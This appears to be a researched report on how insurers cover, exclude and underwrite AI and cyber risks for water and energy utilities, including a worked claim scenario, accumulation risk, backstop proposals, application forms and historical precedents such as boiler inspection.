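Nobody seems to know how widely insurers have adopted Verisk's wording. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but these exclusions are optional. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk representative could not say how many insurers used them. The representative defended the exclusions by saying that without them, insurers "might just walk away from the risk". That is a fair point, since a policy with a narrow exclusion is better than no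 policy.

The most systematic study of the American market is by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, published by the research organisation RAND in September 2026. They examined policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators, along with laws, lawsuits and AI incidents. According to Hinton, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, others cover them, and the largest group does neither.

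The size of this silent group was inferred by elimination. The filings also leave out much of the specialist market, where most standalone AI policies are sold. The study is therefore good evidence that silence is common, but it doesn't provide a precise share.

Not mentioning AI is a problem in some insurance policies but not in others. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that liability policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and that insurance explicitly covering AI will grow as cyber insurance did. RAND thinks that leaving AI unmentioned keeps payment possible but makes disputes more likely.

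Abraham and Sharkey's argument seems strong for injuries. If a policy pays when bad water makes a customer ill, there is no obvious reason for coverage to depend on whether a person or a neural network chose the dose. But insurers can add an exclusion to a silent policy at its next renewal, as they did with many property policies after 2020.

Insurers also have little experience from which to estimate how often, for example, a learned controller might damage a pump. In the databases RAND examined, 60% of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or training data, and 84% of 713 generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

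### A map of AI cover

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. They used public sources up to May 2026, mainly insurers' material, regulatory filings and the trade press. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer claimed to cover the threat, excluded it or left the matter unclear. AI models helped find sources and check consistency, but people made the final judgements.

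For 969 combinations, the product was unrelated to the threat or there was too little public evidence. The other 461 divided as follows:

| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7% figure is consistent with RAND's finding that most insurers are silent. It describes a list in which 14 of the 26 entries are products that offer AI cover, not the policies most companies hold. Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if marketing material named it, even though the contract might be narrower, and they call their count of covered threats an upper bound.

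The map is only moderately useful to infrastructure operators, because it has no category for attacks on control systems and does not include ordinary property insurance. It lists a second Berkley exclusion, for general liability and other policies, which bars claims over the use, deployment or development of AI. That exclusion could remove cover for claims by customers made ill by a machine-learned dosing controller.

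Model drift is probably the covered threat most relevant to a dosing plant. Munich Re has insured it since 2018 by backing guarantees that suppliers give their customers. For example, a supplier could guarantee that its dosing model's error would stay within a stated limit, and Munich Re would insure that guarantee. But guaranteeing a model's performance is different from promising to pay for a damaged pump or for customers who become ill.

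Leung and colleagues also report a mismatch between what insurers offer and what goes wrong. They compared the threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products claimed to cover drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. But incident reports probably understate drift, because a dosing model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news.

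### One attack, policy by policy

Suppose state-linked intruders alter the set points at a water plant. A pump runs against a closed valve until it overheats and breaks, without catching fire. The AI controller fails to switch to its backup when the settings stop making sense, and water containing too much treatment chemical makes several hundred customers ill.

The plant has a property policy with the LMA5400 endorsement, an ordinary cyber policy with a state-attack exclusion, and general liability insurance. The table also shows the effect of some cover the plant could have bought.

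| Loss | Policy | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed pump, $400,000 | Property | Excluded | A malicious act caused the damage |
| | Ordinary cyber | Excluded | It doesn't cover broken equipment |
| | Cyber with physical damage added | Disputed | A state may be responsible |
| Lost income and water tankers, $600,000 | Business interruption | Excluded | The property policy excludes the pump damage |
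| | Cyber | Disputed | A state may be responsible, and the broken pump may have caused most of the stoppage |
| Investigation and restoring software, $250,000 | Cyber | Disputed | A state may be responsible |
| Customers' illness, $5 million | General liability that keeps cover for injuries | Covered | The policy is for injuries to other people |
| | General liability with a total cyber exclusion | Excluded | A cyberattack caused the illness |
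| | Cyber | Excluded | Most such policies exclude bodily injury |
| Losses from the AI's failure to switch to backup | Standalone AI | Disputed | The attack and the AI both contributed |

The wording of the liability policy matters most. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber and Data Limited Exclusion 2* (2025), written for Canadian liability policies, excludes most cyber losses except bodily injury and property damage. With that clause and without the optional cover, insurers would pay $5 million of the $6.25 million, dispute $850,000 and refuse $400,000. The same association's *Cyber and Data Exclusion* (2025) has no such exception, so under that clause insurers would refuse $5.4 million and dispute the rest.

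An insurer might dispute even the claim marked as covered by arguing that excess chlorine is pollution, which many liability policies exclude. Some cyber policies have a similar exclusion. For example, ISO's American cyber form excludes claims over the "dispersal or application" of poisonous chemicals, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2021).

The plant probably couldn't use the AI's failure to recover the cost of the pump from its property insurer, because LMA5400 applies even if another cause contributed to the loss. A standalone AI policy might pay, but its insurer could call the event a cyberattack while the cyber insurer called it an AI failure. Leung and colleagues found that some AI insurers appear to treat attacks on AI as performance failures, whereas standard cyber policies focus on unauthorised access. The plant might also sue the controller's supplier if the contract promised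 that the controller would switch to backup.

### How often operators claim

A 2026 survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders suggests that many costly cyberattacks never lead to an insurance claim. Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment, ran the survey, and Hinton reports the results in *OT Cyberattacks Cost About $1 Million* (2026). A cyberattack had hit operations at 58% of the leaders' organisations in the previous year, and the average loss was $1.04 million. Only 23% listed an insurance claim among the effects of their most significant incident, the least common of the eight effects.

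Claroty did not say whether all 2,000 people answered the question about claims or only those whose organisations had suffered an incident. If only the 1,160 people whose organisations were attacked that year answered, 23% of them listed a claim. If all 2,000 answered, 23% is 460 people, which would be about 40% of the 1,160 if all 460 were in that group.

The survey also doesn't show why the others listed no claim. They may have had no insurance, a loss below the deductible, or a policy that excluded the damage. The figure counts claims rather than payments, so it can't show how often insurers pay.

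Claroty's 58% figure is far above the 1 in 1,500 yearly chance estimated earlier for an average American water system, and the company benefits if attacks seem common and expensive. Part of the difference may come from a broader definition of an attack and the kinds of organisations surveyed. The overall average loss is also a poor guide for a small town, since organisations with fewer than 100 employees lost $321,000 on average, compared with $2.24 million for those with at least 10,000.

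### When many utilities share a controller

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 500 utilities, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It should expect five losses a year, or $5 million. If the losses are independent, it would have more than 12 in a year only about once in 500 years. $20 million would therefore cover its losses in practically any year.

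Now suppose all 500 use the same controller, and there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw disables every one of them. The expected loss is still $5 million a year, but losses are zero in most years and $500 million about once a century, which would bankrupt the same insurer. This is accumulation risk, the danger that one event causes losses to many insured parties at once.

Insurers usually reduce the risk of many customers claiming at once by spreading their business across regions, since a flood in one state doesn't damage pumps in another. That doesn't help if the same faulty update reaches every state overnight. An insurer may not know that its customers share a controller, a contractor or an AI model unless it asks them.

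RAND's study, as Hinton describes it, identifies several ways AI can cause such losses. One attack may work against many AI systems, many companies may depend on the same model or cloud provider, and AI can make ordinary cyberattacks more effective. A court ruling could also make a common practice unlawful for many companies at once.

Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few large AI models the only truly new insurance problem they map. No product they examined covers the combined losses this dependence could cause across many policyholders. The problem is smaller for K-water's models, which the company trains separately for each plant, but they could still share a software library or a faulty update.

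### Proposals for a government backstop

If no insurer can bear the largest losses, someone else must, or the utilities will remain uninsured. Leung and colleagues compare several arrangements, and the table lists five in the order they expect them to develop.

| Arrangement | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Using more than one AI supplier | One failure affects fewer plants | The second system must really be able to take over |
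| An insurer owned by its members | Utilities share ordinary losses and buy outside cover for large ones | Members with the same controller may all claim together |
| A pool among insurers | Insurers share the largest losses | It is hard to define which companies belong in it |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors bear the loss if a specified event happens | There is no agreed measure of an AI failure |
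| A government backstop | Public money pays above a threshold | It is politically difficult and may encourage carelessness |

The usual American model for a backstop is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After a certified attack, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, within overall limits. An insurer with $200 million in premiums and $500 million in losses would pay the first $40 million and a fifth of the remaining $460 million, for a total of $132 million. The government would pay $368 million.

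Copying this law for AI would leave large gaps. It applies only to terrorism, so it would not help if a faulty update stopped 500 pumps by accident. It also shares only losses that insurers have agreed to cover, so it would not pay for damage to a pump if the property policy excludes it. A useful backstop for utilities would have to include accidents and require insurers to offer cover for physical damage.

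Designing one also requires estimating how bad the worst event could be. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have the most severe AI risks priced in advance, as it already requires insurers to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

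For utilities, a more useful estimate would start with a list of which plants share which controllers. A backstop could require that list as a condition of cover. It could also have each utility pay the first part of any loss, so that the utility still has a reason to protect its pumps.

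## How insurers' conditions affect what operators deploy

Before an operator makes a claim, insurers can demand safeguards, charge more for a badly protected plant or refuse to insure it. This process, called underwriting, could in theory keep unsafe learned controllers out of service. But the OT application forms below contain no questions about AI, and the best-documented case of insurers promoting this kind of technology involves city buses.

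### The application form

Underwriting normally begins with a questionnaire. Beazley, a specialist insurer, has a four-page *OT Supplemental Application* and a one-page version (2022) for companies with yearly revenues of $35 million to $250 million. AXIS Insurance's *AXIS Cyber Supplemental Application for Manufacturers and Utilities* (October 2020) asks for more written descriptions. The table shows what each form asks about.

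| Subject | Beazley, four pages | Beazley, one page | AXIS Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of OT from office IT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-factor authentication for access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patching | Yes | No | Only for isolated systems |
| Backups of OT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tests of recovery | Only if revenue exceeds 500 million | No | Yes |
| Running OT without office IT | Only if revenue exceeds 500 million | No | No |
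| A separate safety system | No | No | No |
| AI that advises or controls | No | No | No |

*Cyber Risk Management for Operational Technology (OT) and Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2025), a checklist from the Canadian broker Summit, says underwriters will expect multi-factor authentication (MFA) for suppliers as well as staff, separate IT and OT networks, and offline copies of PLC programs. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone.

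These are sensible priorities. In the SANS survey that Hinton reported, 31% of control-system incidents involved stolen or misused logins shared between IT and OT, and 24% involved a firewall or similar device at the edge of the network.

The forms are much weaker on physical safety. An operator can truthfully say that a firewall separates its plant's networks even if the firewall lets almost everything through. The question about running without office IT doesn't cover whether staff could work the pumps by hand if the PLCs failed. Braham, the Minnesota town whose pump stopped in July 2026, is probably too small to have to complete either Beazley form.

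### What insurers ask about AI

Newer forms for other kinds of business mention AI. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes one from Philadelphia Indemnity on which applicants report what share of their revenue comes from AI software or services, and whether they use generative AI to produce original content. A water company whose neural network sets the chlorine dose could truthfully answer "zero" and "no" without telling the insurer anything about the controller.

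Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that some underwriters ask more searching questions at renewal about where a model's data comes from, whether there is an audit trail and how people oversee the model. But there is no standard list of questions. A British broker quoted in Sellers's *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* said insurers leave brokers to volunteer whatever they think matters. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) reports that the Geneva Association, an international insurers' group, found that methods for checking AI risks were still being tested.

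An operator may have to disclose a learned controller even if the insurer doesn't ask about it. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Insurance Proposal Form*, which cites Singapore's insurance law, requires applicants to disclose every important fact they know or ought to know, and warns that the policy may otherwise be void. A utility would be wise to describe in writing what the controller can change and which protections work independently of it.

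### Inspections and remote scans

Insurers may send an engineer to visit a large industrial customer's site. FM Global (2020), a large commercial property insurer now called FM, announced that its boiler and machinery engineers would start reviewing industrial control systems on routine visits, with support from cybersecurity specialists. The company makes more than 100,000 visits of all kinds each year. An engineer on site can trace a cable and find that the dosing pump's alarm and cut-out share a sensor, which no questionnaire in the table would reveal.

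Smaller customers are more likely to get an automated check. *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling* (Hinton, 2026) describes a system from Mosaic Insurance that can quote and issue a cyber policy in minutes. Mosaic keeps the system running after the policy starts and refers complicated cases to human underwriters.

Trout (2026), who works for the AI insurer AIUC, writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers increasingly scan their customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year. Such a scan could find a PLC exposed to the internet, the weakness behind many of the July 2026 attacks, but it could miss one connected through a forgotten cellular modem. Scans also can't show whether a model gives the right dose during a flood.

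### Missing safeguards and false answers

An insurer can make a safeguard a condition of payment. The Canadian city of Hamilton suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024, and its insurer rejected the claim because the city had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (MFA). The policy did not cover losses linked to missing MFA, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). An outside review found the refusal consistent with the policy, as CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025) reports.

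Hamilton's claim was for $5 million, according to the local broadcaster CHCH, while the attack cost C$18.3 million. The city would have had to pay most of the bill even if the insurer had accepted the claim. It therefore had a strong financial reason, in addition to the policy condition, to finish introducing multi-factor authentication (MFA), but it did not finish in time.

An operator can lose its whole policy over a false answer. After a ransomware attack in May 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to rule that it owed a customer nothing because of the customer's answers about MFA. SeedPod Cyber (2022), an insurance agency, reports that the two companies settled and suggests that the customer may simply have misunderstood the questions.

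The AXIS form requires a senior executive to confirm that the answers are true, and the insurer relies on them when it issues the policy. The legal consequences of a false answer vary by state. Under the form's Oregon notice, for example, an insurer can deny a claim over a false statement only if it shows that the statement was material and that the insurer relied on it.

The form also requires applicants to report any material change in their "activities, products and services" immediately. It's unclear whether that would include replacing a conventional dosing controller with a neural network, which changes how the plant could fail but not the water it sells. Operators should ask the insurer before they switch, because a disagreement about what counts as "material" is much easier to resolve before a loss than after one.

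### How price can reward a safeguard

A simple way to set a price is

premium = expected loss × (1 + loading)

Insurers add a loading to the expected loss to cover their expenses, their profit and the cost of keeping enough money for bad years. If a utility has a 2% yearly chance of a $20 million loss, its expected loss is $400,000 a year. With a 40% loading, full cover costs $400,000 × 1.4 = $560,000 a year.

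Suppose better network separation would halve the chance of a loss and cost $150,000 a year:

| Insurer's response | New premium | Saving | Result after paying for separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies the work and halves the premium | $280,000 | $280,000 | Utility gains $130,000 |
| Can't verify it and gives a 5% discount | $532,000 | $28,000 | Utility loses $122,000 |

The premium would have to fall by about 27% for the utility to break even. Without insurance, the utility would gain from the work, because its expected losses would fall by $200,000 a year. Full insurance with a small discount therefore removes a good reason to make the plant safer. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss.

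Policy limits reduce this problem. If the policy paid only the first $5 million, the utility would bear the other $15 million. Halving the chance of a loss would then save the utility $150,000 a year in expected losses, enough to pay for the separation without any discount. Sellers reports that one or two British insurers cap AI cover at about £250,000. Such a low cap gives customers a strong incentive to be careful, but the cover would help little after a serious accident.

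Checking the work is also too expensive for many small policies. At the same rates, a town insuring a possible loss of $200,000 pays $5,600 a year. Halving its risk would cut the premium by at most $2,800, which might not cover one visit from an engineer.

Conditions elsewhere in the insurance market can hide a discount for safer controls. Federated Rural Electric Insurance Exchange, a member-owned insurer, told Oregon legislators that liability premiums had more than doubled. A competitor had left the market in July 2024, and the future supply of reinsurance was uncertain. A cooperative that made its controls safer in such a year might still see its bill rise sharply.

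### Boilers and nuclear power plants

Steam boilers are the classic example of safety through insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspections. Explosions eventually became much rarer, but boiler design, materials and manufacturing also improved. Massachusetts passed boiler laws after a 1905 factory explosion, and engineers later published a national code.

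These changes make it hard to measure the insurer's own contribution. Comparing insured and uninsured boilers would also be misleading. If an insurer turned away the worst fifth of boilers, and those caused half of all explosions, the boilers it insured would explode only a quarter as often as those it rejected, even if its inspectors made none of them safer.

The boiler example is still encouraging because inspectors could look for definite faults, such as corrosion or a jammed safety valve. They could check a conventional cut-out in the same way. But a neural network doesn't visibly deteriorate, and retraining can change it completely between yearly inspections.

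Nuclear insurers also inspect plants, rate their safety and model possible accidents. Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten and gives insurers part of the credit. Insurers plausibly contributed, but the fall in incidents doesn't show how much, because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects the plants and the industry created its own safety organisation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

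The evidence that insurers can estimate nuclear risk is stronger. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate works out to one incident every four years, and the government's to one every 200 years. Trout writes that the insurers' figure was roughly right, though an insurer can price a risk accurately without reducing it.

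### Studies of cyber insurance

Research on cyber insurance mostly concerns office IT. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) drew on interviews with people in insurance, security and government, and concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Researchers can use interviews to explain how insurers behave, but not to measure how many attacks insurance prevented.

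Insurers have since become stricter. Trout says they now broadly agree on requiring MFA and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. This shows that premiums cover claims, which insurers could achieve without making any customer safer.

A convincing test of whether an insurer's requirement reduces attacks on utilities would need a lot of data. Suppose the requirement cut the yearly chance of a serious attack from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 utilities with the requirement and 2,300 without it. They would also have to assign the requirement at random or find two groups that were otherwise alike. Counting exposed PLCs or completed recovery drills would give an answer sooner, but it wouldn't show directly whether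 fewer people came to harm.

### The theory of regulation by insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to predict whether insurance will make an industry safer. Trout states that AIUC did not fund the research, but a company that sells AI insurance would benefit from the paper's recommendation of compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes.

According to the theory, a company may take too little care even without insurance, because it can't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause, expects a government rescue, or has managers who are too optimistic about rare disasters. Insurance adds moral hazard, which makes the company even less careful, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices encourage more care. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

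A small water company with $2 million in assets could face $5 million in claims if it made customers ill. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $2 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other $3 million of harm. An insurer that would have to pay the full $5 million has a much stronger reason to insist on an independent cut-out.

An insurer's method can affect whether a utility separates its networks. In the network separation example, the uninsured utility would pay for separation, but the fully insured utility with a 5% discount would not. If its insurer and other insurers refused to cover it without separation, the insured utility would probably install it.

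Trout expects insurance to work best against rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, with a specialised insurer, preferably one owned by its customers. Trout applies the theory to companies that develop the most advanced AI, not to utilities. Utilities seem to fit the theory well in one respect, because their serious failures are rare and mostly hurt other people. It is much more doubtful that their insurers can check and enforce precautions, which the theory also requires.

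### Objections for utilities

Insurers have few recorded AI losses to learn from. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. The insurer Allianz says that AI losses are often recorded under other labels and that most insurers can't yet track them. For example, if a learned controller wrecks a pump, the insurer may record only a broken pump.

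Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss record and that AI is much easier to stress-test than a nuclear reactor. An insurer could run a dosing model through thousands of simulated storms before offering a price. But this helps only if the simulator is realistic, and the model may change after the test. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) warns that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones when the technology changes this fast.

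Competition can weaken insurers' conditions. If one insurer requires a yearly drill in manual operation that costs a utility $30,000, and another asks only for a signature, many utilities will choose the second. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged customers to complete paperwork that did nothing for safety. A legal minimum would help, because no insurer could win business by requiring less.

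Insurers can also find it cheaper to avoid liability than to prevent harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. At a water plant, this could keep engineers from learning why the controller set the wrong chemical dose.

Many utilities don't buy all their insurance from ordinary insurers. Some public bodies pay for losses themselves or share them in a pool, and 97.2% of American electric cooperatives belong to Federated. Sharing losses can weaken each member's incentive to be careful. If 50 utilities share every loss equally, a member that causes a $1 million loss pays only $20,000. In a memo on wildfire insurance, the US research laboratory PNNL found that some public programmes had created poor incentives of this kind and shifted costs onto safer members.

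A pool can still be a good private regulator because it keeps the savings when its members have fewer accidents. It also has claims records from all its members and can pay for tests that would be too expensive for one member. The bus trial in Washington State is an example.

### Cases in which insurers influenced deployment

In 2016 a transit insurance pool in Washington State ran a trial of collision warnings on 38 city buses. Cameras detected vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and the system warned the driver, who stayed in control. The pool and the insurer Munich Re America helped pay for the trial. *Active Safety Collision Warning Pilot in Washington State* (Spears, Lutin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the buses covered 352,129 miles in three months.

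The trial's control group was a set of buses in Spokane on which the system recorded dangerous situations but gave no warnings. Buses with active warnings had 72% fewer forward-collision events and 43% fewer pedestrian events per mile than the control buses. Spears and colleagues applied these reductions to 13 years of the pool's claims and estimated that the system could have avoided $20 million in collision claims, a reduction of 58.5%.

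This is good evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that claims would fall by more than half. The events were near misses identified by the system itself, and the control buses ran in one city. None of the equipped buses hit a pedestrian or cyclist, but that would not have been surprising even without the system. The seven agencies' other buses had nine such collisions in the same period. If there were 700 of those buses, a group of 38 at the same collision rate would have had none about 61% of the time. Spears and colleagues call for a much larger test.

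The system costs about $7,375 per bus and would save an estimated $1,471 to $2,514 a year, so it would pay for itself in roughly three to five years. Drivers called it distracting in 63% of their survey responses. Their most common complaint was false warnings about pedestrians, often people waiting at a bus stop. Three agencies nevertheless kept the system after the trial.

One of them, Pierce Transit, then won a federal grant for a larger project that included automatic emergency braking. The Federal Transit Administration's *Transit Automation Case Study* (2020) reports that in February 2020 the team postponed automatic braking on buses carrying passengers but continued with the warnings. Its reasons included liability and safety, and it wanted the original manufacturer involved before going further.

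Fear of liability therefore helped keep the system in an advisory role, but there is no sign that an insurer demanded this. The trial also did not establish that safer buses earned cheaper insurance. Mass Transit's *Sensing danger utilizing collision avoidance technology* reports only that a member of the pool's board thought a large drop in collisions could lead to discussions about lower costs.

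Energy and water seem to have no similarly documented case. Insurers may have influenced such projects in private negotiations, but nobody has published evidence that an insurance condition delayed the use of a learned grid controller or that a discount led a water company to install a learned controller.

Insurance could plausibly either deter or encourage the use of AI. Phillips (2026) writes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though some haven't used them. A utility that can't insure a learned controller may keep its old one, or use the new one only for advice. But a supplier's insured performance guarantee might persuade a cautious utility to try a dosing model.

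Two policy proposals would give insurers a larger role. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies with limits in the billions could be available by 2030 if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring, but that a collapse of critical infrastructure would need special arrangements. Compulsory insurance would make a water plant safer only if the insurer checked the controller and its independent cut-out. Without those checks, the plant would pay premiums and still use an untested model to set the dose.
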